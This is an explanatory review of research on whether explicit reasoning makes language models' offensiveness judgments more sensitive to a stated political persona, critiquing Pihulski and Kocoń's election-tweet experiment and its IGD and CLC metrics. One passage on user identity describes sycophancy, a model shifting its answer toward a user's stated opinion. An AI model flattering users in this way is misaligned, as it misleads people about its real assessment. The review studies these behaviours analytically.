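# Does explicit reasoning make language-model judgments more sensitive to a stated persona, and where does the effect fail?

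## Personas, explicit reasoning and judgments without one right answer

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge a text as a particular person would. The prompt includes a persona, which describes the person's politics, nationality, age or other traits, and an instruction to answer from that viewpoint. Researchers have used personas to simulate survey respondents and to predict how different readers will react to the same post. Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, but it is not obvious whether this makes the answer depend more or less on the persona.

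Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected tweets and asked five Americans whether each was offensive. Three said yes and two said no to a tweet from the 2020 American election, "#DISGUSTING #Democrats terrorize old folks just before #elections2020" (slightly reworded in the paper so that nobody can trace the original).

Suppose a model judges the tweet twice, once for a far-right persona and once for a progressive one. The verdicts here are invented for illustration. If the model has to answer immediately, it might label the tweet offensive both times, since "disgusting" and "terrorize" are harsh words whoever reads them. If it reasons first, it might write that the far-right reader already distrusts Democrats and tolerates rough language from his own side, and then answer "not offensive". For the progressive reader, it might write that the tweet accuses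 her party of frightening the elderly, and answer "offensive". Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, ran such a comparison on 300 election tweets from the same collection.

Neither verdict is wrong in the way that an incorrect sum is. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes how researchers who work on language data used to treat disagreement between annotators as noise around one true label, but now increasingly treat it as information about how people differ. Some of it is still noise, because instructions are vague and annotators get tired. But much of the disagreement over a tweet like this one comes from readers' values, so the question "is it offensive?" is incomplete without specifying to whom, which a persona does.

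### Four places where a viewpoint can enter a prompt

The simplest persona prompt is one sentence. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) completed "You are a" with 162 roles, including a gay person, a basketball player and Fidel Castro. They put the sentence in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's text, when the model allowed it. Such a short phrase might work because the name of a role calls up its cultural associations, an explanation that *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats from earlier work.

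Other personas are much more detailed. One of Pihulski and Kocoń's is Linda Carter, a 38-year-old American and moderate conservative who "values civility and tradition, dislikes extreme rhetoric from both sides". Her profile adds that she might find overtly vulgar or conspiratorial tweets offensive even when they come from the right. That line nearly gives the model the verdict for a whole class of tweets. Given only "You are a conservative", the model would have to infer all of this.

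An identity or an opinion can get into a prompt in four ways, only some of which are personas. The same tweet can illustrate all four.

A persona can be **a role the model adopts**. If the prompt is "You are a far-right voter. Is this tweet offensive?", the model answers in the first person, as the voter. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), for example, assigns the model the role of a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit.

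Some prompts ask the model to predict a third person's judgment, as in "How would a far-right voter label this tweet?" *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt that lists a person's gender, race, age, education and political affiliation and asks how such a person would rate the toxicity of a text. Pihulski and Kocoń write of models that "adopt" a perspective, but their instruction also asks for the label that the described person might give. The difference between adopting a perspective and predicting a judgment may matter in practice, because a model that refuses to speak as an extremist could still report what an extremist would say.

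**The user's own identity or opinion.** A user might write, "I'm a progressive and I think this tweet is vile. Is it offensive?" This reveals the user's viewpoint without asking the model to adopt it. If the model's answer shifts towards that viewpoint, researchers call this sycophancy. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish between users who state an identity and users who state an opinion. When the user gives only an identity, the model has to infer what such a user thinks before it can agree.

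**A person described in the case being judged.** Replacing "Democrats" with "Republicans" in the tweet, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, changes the identity of the people being discussed. BBQ, a set of questions about social bias that Luz de Araujo and Roth included in their tests, works the same way. A short passage mentions two people, and the question asks which of them something is true of. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". A model that picks one of the two because of that person's group has reacted to an identity, even though the question isn't about anyone's viewpoint.

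Only the first two are personas in the sense used here. The categories are easy to confuse because the same words can be used for any of them. Fu and colleagues took descriptions of American voter types from the Pew Research Center, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", and used them in some prompts as the user's background and in others as the model's own role. The benchmark *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) compares "I am" followed by a politician's name with "You are" followed by the same name. The usual terms make fewer distinctions. *AI YOU Town* (2026) follows an earlier survey by Tseng and colleagues in dividing the field into role-playing, where the model keeps to a fixed persona, and personalization, where it adapts to its user. Neither category clearly covers the predicted third person or the people in the case.

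A change in the answer means different things depending on which part of the prompt caused it. If a persona caused it, the change was requested. A change caused by the user's opinion may be sensible tailoring or flattery. When the cause is a detail about a person in the case being judged, the change is often a bias, though some facts about people, such as a patient's age, should affect the answer.

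### Sensitivity, fidelity and stability

"The model takes the persona into account" can mean several things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Persona sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when only the persona changes. For example, an experimenter can change the persona from "far-right" to "progressive", keep the tweet, the instruction and the settings fixed, and count how often the label changes. This requires no data from real people.

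Persona fidelity is how closely the answers given under a persona match those of real people who fit it. Here the experimenter does need real far-right and progressive readers, or at least records of their answers. Sensitivity does not guarantee fidelity, as an invented example shows:

- Far-right persona: the model answers "not offensive"; most far-right readers say "offensive".
- Progressive persona: the model answers "offensive"; most progressive readers say "not offensive".

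The model's answer changes as much as it can, and it is wrong both times. A milder case seems more likely in practice, where the two groups of readers mostly agree about a tweet but the model relies on a stereotype to predict that they differ. More sensitivity is therefore not always better, because when the groups agree, a faithful answer stays the same for both.

People who fit a persona do not all answer alike, which complicates fidelity. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring an individual's label from the group's tendency. If 60 of 100 far-right readers do not find the tweet offensive, the verdict "not offensive" matches those 60 and misses the other 40, and no single verdict for that persona can match more readers.

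Stability is how consistently a model gives the same answer when the question and the persona stay the same in substance. One can test it by asking the identical question several times or by rewording it. To test the effect of rewording, Luz de Araujo and Roth ran "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it alongside their 162 personas. Since all thirty mean the same thing, any difference between the answers they produce comes from the wording.

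Without such a check a sensitivity figure is hard to read. Suppose a model changes its label on 10 of 100 tweets when someone merely rephrases the far-right persona. If it changes 12 of 100 when the persona becomes progressive, there is little reason to credit the politics with the difference. (People are not perfectly stable either. Xu and Jurgens point to work in which annotators contradicted their own earlier labels, and this limits how closely any model could match them.)

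Beck and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions under the names sensitivity, performance and robustness. They measure sensitivity by comparing answers given with a profile to answers given without one, whereas the tweet example compares one persona with another. A model could change its answers whenever it is given a profile but still give the same answers for every profile.

### How a model comes to reason before it answers

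A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Explicit reasoning is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, so the answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. The three main ways to get a model to do this are not interchangeable.

The oldest method needs only a prompt and leaves the model's training unchanged. In chain-of-thought prompting, the experimenter asks an ordinary model to think step by step, either in a short phrase or by giving it a few worked examples to imitate. The instruction can constrain the response quite tightly. The prompt in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* calls for smaller steps, limits the reasoning to 100 words, specifies the format of the final answer and ends with the first number of a list, which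 the model then continues.

That training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and the model is rewarded for the kind they prefer. A reasoning model has gone through a further stage, often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It works on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and is rewarded for correct final answers. Over many rounds, it learns to write long reasoning without being asked. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known open example. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) therefore separate three conditions: an RLHF model that answers directly, the same model with chain-of-thought prompting, and an RLVR model built on the same base. Chain-of-thought prompting adds only reasoning text,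 but the RLVR model has also been trained differently, so a difference in its results could come from that training rather than from the visible reasoning.

A thinking mode, such as the one in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, offers a cleaner comparison because it turns reasoning on or off within the same model, so the training is identical in both conditions. If a model encloses its reasoning in tags, experimenters can also force reasoning off by inserting an empty pair of tags, so the model goes straight to its answer. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses this method.

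The option to turn reasoning off is disappearing from the strongest current models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra does not accept the reasoning effort "none", though some cheaper models in the same family do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that tries to disable thinking returns an error. Experimenters can still raise or lower the effort in these models, but this only compares more reasoning with less, rather than with none.

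Turning thinking on also does not guarantee that the model reasons before it answers. Claude's thinking is adaptive, so the model decides whether a request needs it, and a short question about a tweet may look too easy. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given personas at low and medium effort, its output was always exactly ten tokens long, too short for a chain of reasoning. The researchers suspected that the system had classed most of their questions as not needing one.

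A reasoning trace is either the reasoning text itself or the summary of it that a provider shows, and the two can differ. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Claude Fable 5's raw reasoning text is never returned. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether the persona played a part in such a model's reasoning without the full record.

### Two opposed expectations

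Pihulski and Kocoń hypothesized that models equipped with reasoning would be better at simulating another person's perspective, probably because such judgments take several steps. To predict how a reader described as "moderate conservative, values civility" would judge a particular tweet, a model has to work out whom the tweet attacks, whether the reader sides with the target, and how much rudeness she tolerates. A model that writes these steps down can use each one for the next, whereas one that must answer immediately has to handle them all at once and can easily default to what most people would say.

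A little notation, adapted from Pihulski and Kocoń, makes the point more exact. Let *i* number the different reasoning texts that a model might write about a tweet, let *wᵢ* be the probability that it writes text *i*, and let *pᵢ* be the probability that it answers "offensive" after that text. The overall probability of "offensive" is then the weighted average

P(offensive) = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … + *wₙpₙ*.

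They used the formula to justify treating repeated answers as draws from one distribution, but it also shows where a persona can affect the judgment. When the model answers without reasoning, the persona can shift only a single probability, but when the model reasons first, the persona can also shift the weights by making some lines of thought more likely than others. For example, the model may be likely to write "He would see this as fair comment" under one persona and unlikely to under another, and once written, that sentence nearly determines the verdict.

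The formula does not guarantee that reasoning will make judgments more sensitive to the persona. If the model writes much the same text for every persona, the weights hardly change. For example, it might define "offensive" in general terms, list insults and attacks on groups, find one of each in the tweet and judge it offensive, without considering the persona after the first sentence. Ni and colleagues give two reasons to worry about something like this. RLVR rewards a model for reaching the one answer that the checker accepts, which prepares it poorly for questions with several valid answers. They also cite psychological work suggesting that deliberation can make decisions worse when the criteria are hard to put into words, as the criteria for what offends a person often are. But they allow that reasoning could help, since a model could explore and compare different opinions before it answers.

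Their task was slightly different, however, because it involved predicting how a whole group of annotators splits. A model that settles on one answer is bound to do badly at that. The consequence is less clear with a persona, because "what would this reader say?" looks more like a question with a definite answer. Suppose a model that was not trained to settle on one answer says "offensive" in 4 of 10 runs for the far-right persona and in 7 of 10 for the progressive one. A model with that training might give 0 and 10. The variation within each persona would disappear and the gap between them would grow, so sensitivity would rise. The trained model might instead give 10 and 10, which would remove the gap. The model settles on one answer in both cases, but only in the first does it treat the persona as part of the problem.

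## How sensitivity to a persona is measured

To test whether reasoning raises sensitivity, an experimenter has to measure how much changing the persona changes the model's labels, both with and without reasoning, and compare the two results. Suppose switching from the far-right to the progressive persona flips 12 of 100 labels without reasoning and 40 of 100 with it. Reasoning then seems to have raised sensitivity by 28 percentage points, but that difference isolates the effect of reasoning only if the two conditions are otherwise the same, which they rarely are.

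### Comparing reasoning with no reasoning

The weakest design compares a reasoning model with different models that don't reason. Among small models, Pihulski and Kocoń compared Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, to Google's Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-4B, none of which reasoned. Gemma and Mistral come from other companies, which chose their own training text and rules about what to refuse. Qwen3-4B is the closest match, but it has half as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. Any of these differences could change how a model responds to a persona. Qwen3-8B can also run with thinking off, which would have made a much better comparison, but they left it on throughout.

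A better comparison uses models trained from the same base model, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the large models in the same study. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the reasoning model, reports that both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they share their size and original training text. Their later training differs but overlaps. R1 reused some of V3's non-reasoning examples, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distilling reasoning ability from an R1-series model into V3, the "non-reasoning" model. This distillation probably made the two more alike. Comparing them can't separate the effect of the visible reasoning from that of the different training.

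Ni and colleagues built similar pairs at five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They left out a 7-billion pair because its base was a specialised mathematics model. They also crossed reasoning with other choices, such as whether the prompt contained worked examples and whether the model stated a probability or the experimenters estimated one from ten answers. Reasoning might have an effect under one of these arrangements but not another. Following official advice, they sampled the reasoning models at a slightly lower temperature (the setting that controls randomness), 0.6 instead of 0.7, so a small difference remained within each pair.

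Chain-of-thought prompting keeps the model the same and changes the prompt, but the added instruction can affect more than whether the model reasons. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) told models to think step by step "in-character". This instruction also reminds the model of its persona, and the reminder alone could make it follow the persona more closely. Without the instruction, the models matched human annotators less well, especially in picking out the words that justified a label, but that result doesn't measure sensitivity to the persona. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require a direct-answer prompt with the same reminder.

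The strongest of the four designs turns thinking on and off in a single checkpoint (one fixed set of trained weights). Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used this design in *Synthetic Personalities*, where models imitated 500 participants in a German household survey. They varied the model and the amount and format of the information about each person, and ran every combination with and without thinking.

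Even here the two conditions differ in more than the reasoning text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen's developers trained the model on both thinking and non-thinking examples, with an empty thinking block in the latter. The model may have learned different behavior from each set. An empty block also doesn't guarantee an answer without reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used another model to check three Qwen3 models' answers to mathematics and science questions with thinking off. It found reasoning in 92 to 100% of the visible answers. This matters less for the offensive tweet if the experimenter accepts only a one-word label, which leaves the model no room to reason in its answer.

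Further training can also make a model's non-thinking mode more like its thinking mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with thinking off. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its internal activations moved a little over halfway towards those of thinking mode. Someone who downloads a modified version of a model should therefore check whether turning thinking off still prevents explicit reasoning.

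Length limits can also distort the results, because a model may run out of tokens before it answers. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a set of school mathematics problems, with the same token limit whether thinking was on or off. At 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% without thinking and 18.0% with it, and 98.6% of the thinking responses had hit the limit. Thinking mode caught up only at 2,048 tokens. In a persona experiment, labels guessed from such unfinished responses could look like a failure to follow the persona.

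Another method varies how much of the same chain of thought a model can use before it judges. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models that judge images and video, has a model write one chain of thought, cuts it off after 0, 128, 256 or more tokens, and measures the probability of each label at each cutoff. "No reasoning" can then mean either a chain of thought cut to zero tokens or thinking turned off, and for some models these differ because the thinking prompt contains an extra line or flag. Those models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the empty chain of thought than with thinking off.

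### Correlating the answers of different personas

Counting changed labels is enough to measure sensitivity to two personas, but Pihulski and Kocoń used four personas in three languages. They had each model judge 297 tweets under each of the twelve combinations, a total of 3,564 prompts. They recorded 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive", which gives a column of ones and zeros for each combination.

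They then calculated the Pearson correlation, *r*, between every two columns. It is 1 if the columns are identical and −1 if they are always opposite. At 0, knowing one persona's label for a tweet doesn't help to predict the other's. This gives a 12 × 12 matrix in which any two personas share a block of nine correlations, one for each pairing of languages. The block averages for DeepSeek-R1 are below. The diagonal shows how well a persona's answers in one language correlate with its answers in another.

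| | Far right | Moderate conservative | Progressive left | Centrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far right | 0.86 | 0.11 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Moderate conservative | | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Progressive left | | | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Centrist | | | | 0.80 |

A low correlation is easy to misread when answers are binary. Pihulski and Kocoń give the example of the Polish moderate conservative and the American progressive. On the 252 tweets for which both had a usable answer, *r* was only 0.27, yet they agreed on 135 tweets, or 54%:

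- Both personas: "offensive" on 103 tweets.
- Neither persona: "offensive" on 32 tweets.
- Only the moderate conservative: "offensive" on 114 tweets.
- Only the progressive: "offensive" on 3 tweets.

The two personas agreed on 54% of the tweets, which isn't especially high, since they would agree on about 44% if each assigned labels at random but at the same rates. In nearly all the disagreements, the moderate conservative called the tweet offensive and the progressive did not. The moderate conservative called 217 tweets offensive and the progressive 106, and with totals that far apart *r* could not have exceeded 0.34. The two personas may order the tweets in much the same way and differ mainly in how strict they are, although the observed *r* of 0.27 on its own would suggest that they object to different tweets.

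Agreement can make two personas' judgments look more closely related than they are. If two personas each call 95 of 100 tweets offensive and choose the exceptions independently, they will agree on about 90 tweets, but their correlation will be about 0. It is safest to report both agreement and correlation, along with how often each persona uses each label.

### Inter-Group Differentiation and Cross-Language Consistency

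Pihulski and Kocoń condensed each matrix into two scores. Inter-Group Differentiation (IGD) is meant to show how well a model separates the political groups. Let *m₁* to *m₆* be the average correlations for the six pairs of different personas. Then

IGD = 1000 × Var(*m₁*, *m₂*, …, *m₆*),

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A higher score is supposed to be better.

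For DeepSeek-R1, the six averages are 0.11, −0.31, 0.07, 0.35, 0.71 and 0.39, and their mean is 0.22. The squared distances from that mean add up to about 0.60, and dividing by six gives a variance of 0.100. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an IGD of about 100, which agrees with the published 100.03.

Two pairs account for most of this. The far-right and progressive personas contribute 0.281 because they often give opposite answers, as one would hope. The moderate conservative and the centrist contribute almost as much, 0.240, because their answers are so similar. If the model learned to tell these two apart, so that the correlation between their answers fell from 0.71 to 0.35 and nothing else changed, IGD would drop to about 59 even though the personas had become more distinct.

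IGD measures how unequal the correlations between pairs of personas are, not how low they are. If all four personas gave mutually uncorrelated answers, each of the six average correlations would be 0, so the variance and IGD would also be 0. If a model ignored the persona and gave the same answers for all four, the six averages would be 1 and IGD would again be 0, so the score can't distinguish full separation from none. IGD is higher when some personas are opposed and others are close, as with DeepSeek-R1. Real political groups may well differ in that way, but this is an assumption that has to be checked with data from real people. The simple mean of the six correlations, 0.22 here, would at least distinguish the two extreme cases.

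Cross-Language Consistency (CLC) uses the spread inside the blocks. For each of the ten blocks in the table, Pihulski and Kocoń took the variance of its nine correlations, and then averaged:

CLC = 1000 × [Var(*B₁*) + Var(*B₂*) + … + Var(*B₁₀*)] / 10,

where *B₁* to *B₁₀* are the blocks. Lower is better. If the relation between the far-right and the progressive persona is the same whichever languages one compares, the entries of their block are nearly equal and the variance is small.

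Each of the four blocks on the diagonal also contains three entries of exactly 1.00, because each column correlates perfectly with itself. These entries account for about two-thirds of DeepSeek-R1's CLC of 3.9. They are useful, although they look like an oversight. Without them, if a persona's answers correlated at only 0.3 between every two languages, its block would have zero variance and the persona would seem perfectly consistent. Including them raises the block's variance to 0.11, which adds 11 points to CLC.

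A model that gives the same answers whatever the persona or language gets a CLC of 0, the best possible score, so CLC means little without a separate measure of sensitivity. CLC would also count reasonable differences between nationalities as inconsistency, because the researchers changed the persona's nationality together with the language, pairing Americans with English, Poles with Polish and Russians with Russian. For example, a Polish conservative may have good reason to judge an American election tweet differently from an American conservative.

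Yang and colleagues used a measure without IGD's flaw, Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among a set of judges with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when all personas agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, so identical personas and uncorrelated ones get very different scores. On 500 social media posts that might contain hate speech, Mistral-Medium's alpha was 0.57 among political personas and at least 0.83 among every other kind, such as ages or religions, which suggests that the model is sensitive to politics. Qwen3-32B's alpha was between 0.52 and 0.66 for every kind of persona, so it may be sensitive to all of them or simply unstable. Comparing repeated runs of the same persona would show which.

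### What happens to undecided answers

Reasoning models can give different answers to the same prompt, so Pihulski and Kocoń asked each of their three reasoning models for five answers per prompt and used the majority label. If the answers split 3–2, they dropped the item as too uncertain. This removed 331 of the 3,564 items for DeepSeek-R1, 329 for o4-mini and 802 for Qwen3-8B.

The rule can make personas look more distinct than they are. Suppose the model gives clear and opposite answers for two personas on 60 tweets, with each persona offended by half of them, and answers as if by coin toss on another 40. The correlation over all 100 tweets would be about −0.6. If the rule removed all 40 coin-toss tweets, the correlation would be −1. In practice about six of them would remain, because five coin tosses come out 5–0 or 4–1 three times in eight, and this would have to happen for both personas.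 The correlation would then be about −0.9.

Random answers pull both positive and negative correlations towards 0. Removing random answers spreads the correlations out, and IGD measures that spread.

The rule can also hide a real effect. If a model calls a tweet "offensive" in none of five answers with the far-right persona and in three of five with the progressive one, the persona probably mattered, but the rule excludes the tweet. Leonardelli and colleagues, who collected the tweets, found that narrow majorities among human annotators contained information. When they trained a classifier only on tweets that had split the annotators 3–2, it scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.51 when they replaced those labels with random ones. Variation in a model's answers is different from disagreement among five people, though, and Pihulski and Kocoń did not use the human labels,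 so nobody knows whether the model's answers vary on the same tweets that divided the annotators.

The more serious problem for comparing models is that only the reasoning models went through this filter, while the others kept all their items. For the small models, the researchers chose the more probable of the two labels, so a probability of 0.51 counted as much as one of 0.99. This probably had a limited effect, because 84% of the probabilities from Gemma, Qwen3-4B and Mistral were at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. The effect of filtering on DeepSeek-R1 is probably limited too. In the comparison of the Polish moderate conservative with the American progressive, 45 of the 297 tweets were missing. If a similar share were missing everywhere and their labels would have been random, including them would shrink the correlations by about 15% and lower IGD from 100 to roughly 72, still far above DeepSeek-V3's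 1.6.

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers dropped 3–2 splits because a 90% confidence interval around them includes 0.5. With the more usual 95% interval, they would have dropped 4–1 splits too.

An experimenter can avoid dropping any data. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reads the probability of each point on a five-point scale and compares whole distributions. This takes a single pass when the model answers directly, but a reasoning model needs many runs because the probabilities depend on its reasoning, which varies between runs. Another option is to keep every item and report its uncertainty separately. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, score consistency within a persona by entropy, which is 0 if all answers are the same and 1 if they are evenly spread. A 3–2 split scores 0.97 and a 4–1 split 0.72, so the answers to some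 of the items that Pihulski and Kocoń kept were far from consistent.

### Separating the persona from its wording

Luz de Araujo and Roth ran 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", written by GPT-4, alongside their 162 personas. The paraphrases show how much wording alone can change a model's answers. A prompt with no persona served as a second baseline. Each of the seven models chose its most likely token at every step, so chance played no part in the answers.

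For every model and dataset, the answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases, and the answers to the paraphrases mostly stayed close to the no-persona baseline. This is good evidence that models respond to what a persona means.

The same experiment shows that statistical significance is not enough to establish sensitivity to a persona. On questionnaires about attitudes such as altruism and traditionalism, the real personas produced significant differences in 44 of 49 combinations of model and attitude. The control prompts, which only paraphrased "helpful assistant", produced them in 35. Without this control, an experimenter could have mistaken effects of wording for effects of persona.

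The control only tests rewordings of one role that is close to how these models behave by default. Rewording a social identity may have a larger effect. For example, Gemma 7B refused to answer 28.7% of the time as a "black person" and 3.0% of the time as an "african-american person". A stricter control would paraphrase each persona, such as by replacing "far-right voter" with "voter on the far right".

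*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares the effect of rewording a demographic description with the effect of changing the simulated participant's design. It tests three wordings and four designs, using two models on two psychological studies. Where wording mattered least relative to design, the score varied by 1.3 points across wordings and 8.1 across designs. Where it mattered most, the figures were 2.4 and 3.2, so the spread from wording was three-quarters as large as the spread from design.

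Conclusions about a group can also depend on how the prompt indicates that group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that several cues for the same race shift a model's answers by different amounts. Beck and colleagues also report that the prompt's formulation has a strong influence. For this reason, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* repeats its tests on all 23 models with a second, interview-style template.

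Some of the change in ratings may come from adding any text to the prompt, whatever its content. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tests this with placebos, irrelevant facts inserted where the demographic details would go. Some placebos changed the ratings more than real demographic details did, but their effects followed no clear pattern, while the demographic effects were more systematic. A consistent direction of change across many texts and wordings is therefore better evidence of persona sensitivity than the size of the change.

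Pihulski and Kocoń's translations of their personas are a rough substitute for paraphrases, which they did not include. DeepSeek-R1's answers for the same persona correlate at 0.80 or more on average across languages, even though the persona's nationality also changes. No two different personas reach that level, but the moderate conservative and the centrist correlate at 0.71, close enough that a paraphrase test would have been useful.

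## Political personas in large models with and without reasoning

The main evidence that reasoning makes models more sensitive to a persona is Pihulski and Kocoń's experiment with election tweets. They translated 300 tweets from Leonardelli and colleagues' collection into Polish and Russian with DeepL, a machine-translation service. About 7% of the translations contained errors, most often because DeepL left the end of a tweet in English. Placeholders for user names also sometimes caused it to leave tweets untranslated. The researchers corrected the errors by hand and discarded three tweets that were too unclear to translate, leaving 297.

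The researchers wrote profiles like Linda Carter's for four political types: a far-right conservative, a moderate conservative, a progressive and a centrist. The model had to label each tweet offensive or not offensive, as that person might. Across the four personas and three languages, each model received 3,564 prompts. The reasoning models answered every prompt five times, giving 17,820 answers per model.

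Two models that were probably large, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, reasoned before they answered. DeepSeek-V3, which is as large as R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answered without reasoning. The sizes of o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini are not public, but the researchers grouped GPT-4.1-mini with the small models.

### Results for the DeepSeek and OpenAI models

The reasoning models scored far higher on Inter-Group Differentiation (IGD), the researchers' measure of how well a model separates the political groups. The last two columns below are averages of their published correlations.

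| Model | Reasoning | IGD | Far right vs. progressive | Different personas (average) | Same persona, different languages (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 100.03 | −0.37 to −0.24 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 89.28 | −0.22 to 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 1.58 | 0.48 to 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 8.09 | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

IGD rewards unequal correlations rather than low ones, but the result doesn't depend on that flaw, because the simple average correlation between different personas is also much lower in R1 than in V3.

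V3's answers barely depended on the persona. Its answers under the far-right and progressive personas correlated about as strongly as those under any other two personas. Changing the persona altered its labels about as much as changing the language did. V3's answers correlated at 0.67 on average when only the persona changed and at 0.65 when only the language changed. R1's answers correlated at 0.23 when only the persona changed and at 0.83 when only the language changed.

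Random variation in V3's answers can't explain this, because it pulls correlations towards zero. It might make a strongly negative correlation between the far-right and progressive answers look weak, but it couldn't turn it into an average of 0.55.

R1's personas differed partly in how readily the model called tweets offensive. Among the tweets for which R1 gave a clear label in all three languages, it called about 83% offensive as the moderate conservative, 80% as the centrist, 42% as the progressive and 31% as the far-right persona. A model could produce much of this pattern by treating two of the personas as strict and two as tolerant, regardless of which side a tweet attacks.

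But a difference in strictness alone can't produce a negative correlation. If the far-right and progressive personas ranked the tweets in the same order and differed only in how offensive a tweet had to be before they objected, every tweet that offended the more tolerant persona would also offend the stricter one. With R1, the two personas mostly objected to different tweets. Given the rates above and an average correlation of −0.31, only about 6 tweets in 100 would offend both, compared with 13 if their judgments were independent. This is the best evidence in the study that R1 used the content of the personas' politics. The pattern also fits partisans who excuse rudeness from their own side, though the researchers did not check which tweets each persona objected to.

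### Why DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the most informative pair

R1 and V3 share a base model, so neither size nor general knowledge of American politics is likely to explain why only R1 separated the personas. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Pihulski and Kocoń don't specify which release of either model they used.

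OpenAI's models are a less closely matched pair. Their version dates are two days apart in April 2025, and they differ in the same direction, from 8.09 to 89.28. But it is hard to attribute that gap to reasoning without knowing whether they share a base model.

Even R1 and V3 differ in more than whether they reason before answering, because R1 went through several further stages of training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to the base model, rewarding correct answers in mathematics, code and logic. This produced an experimental model, R1-Zero, whose long reasoning often mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek then used more readable examples of reasoning, followed by more reinforcement learning, to develop a model that could generate further training data. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), it then went back to the base model and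 trained it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.

The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which covered more than reasoning. DeepSeek added general instructions and preference-based rewards in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. A separate safety reward model assessed the entire response, including the reasoning. Such training could easily affect how a model labels offensive tweets, whether or not it reasons about each tweet.

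V3 made little use of the persona, even though DeepSeek had distilled reasoning into it. This is only slight evidence that training on reasoning isn't enough by itself to make a model use a persona, because V3 received much less of that training than R1 did.

Training can also change a model's answer while its stated reasons stay similar. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) reports an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, trained on the opinions of one right-leaning respondent to an American election survey. The model disagreed with a political statement before training and agreed with it afterwards. It appealed to "equal opportunity" both times, though it framed the idea differently. If R1's training had a similar effect, its labels for the far-right persona could differ from V3's even where the two models would give similar arguments.

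Pihulski and Kocoń did not run two conditions that would help to distinguish between these explanations. The first is V3 with an instruction to reason step by step about the described person before answering, and the second is R1 with an empty reasoning block, so that it has to answer immediately. If V3 began to separate the personas once it reasoned, the written reasoning would explain much of the effect. R1's training would explain much of it if R1 still separated the personas without reasoning. Both explanations could be partly true, and an empty block may not fully suppress R1's reasoning. The test is feasible because the weights of both models are public.

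### Is reasoning "crucial"?

Pihulski and Kocoń conclude that reasoning capabilities are "crucial" for simulating ideological and cultural views of offensive content. Their data support the narrower claim that two reasoning models from early 2025 responded to these personas much more than two non-reasoning models from about the same time. The data also support their point that size alone isn't enough, since V3 is one of the largest models in the study but separated the personas less than GPT-4.1-mini did.

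The result is harder to interpret because some of the profiles, like Linda Carter's, partly describe how the person labels tweets. The researchers also refer to a persona "that downplays offensiveness". V3 received the same hints as R1, so these hints can't explain the gap between the two on their own. But R1 may simply be better at applying a stated rule to a tweet, rather than at knowing what a moderate conservative would find offensive. Repeating the experiment with only "a moderate conservative" as the persona would show how much of R1's sensitivity remains.

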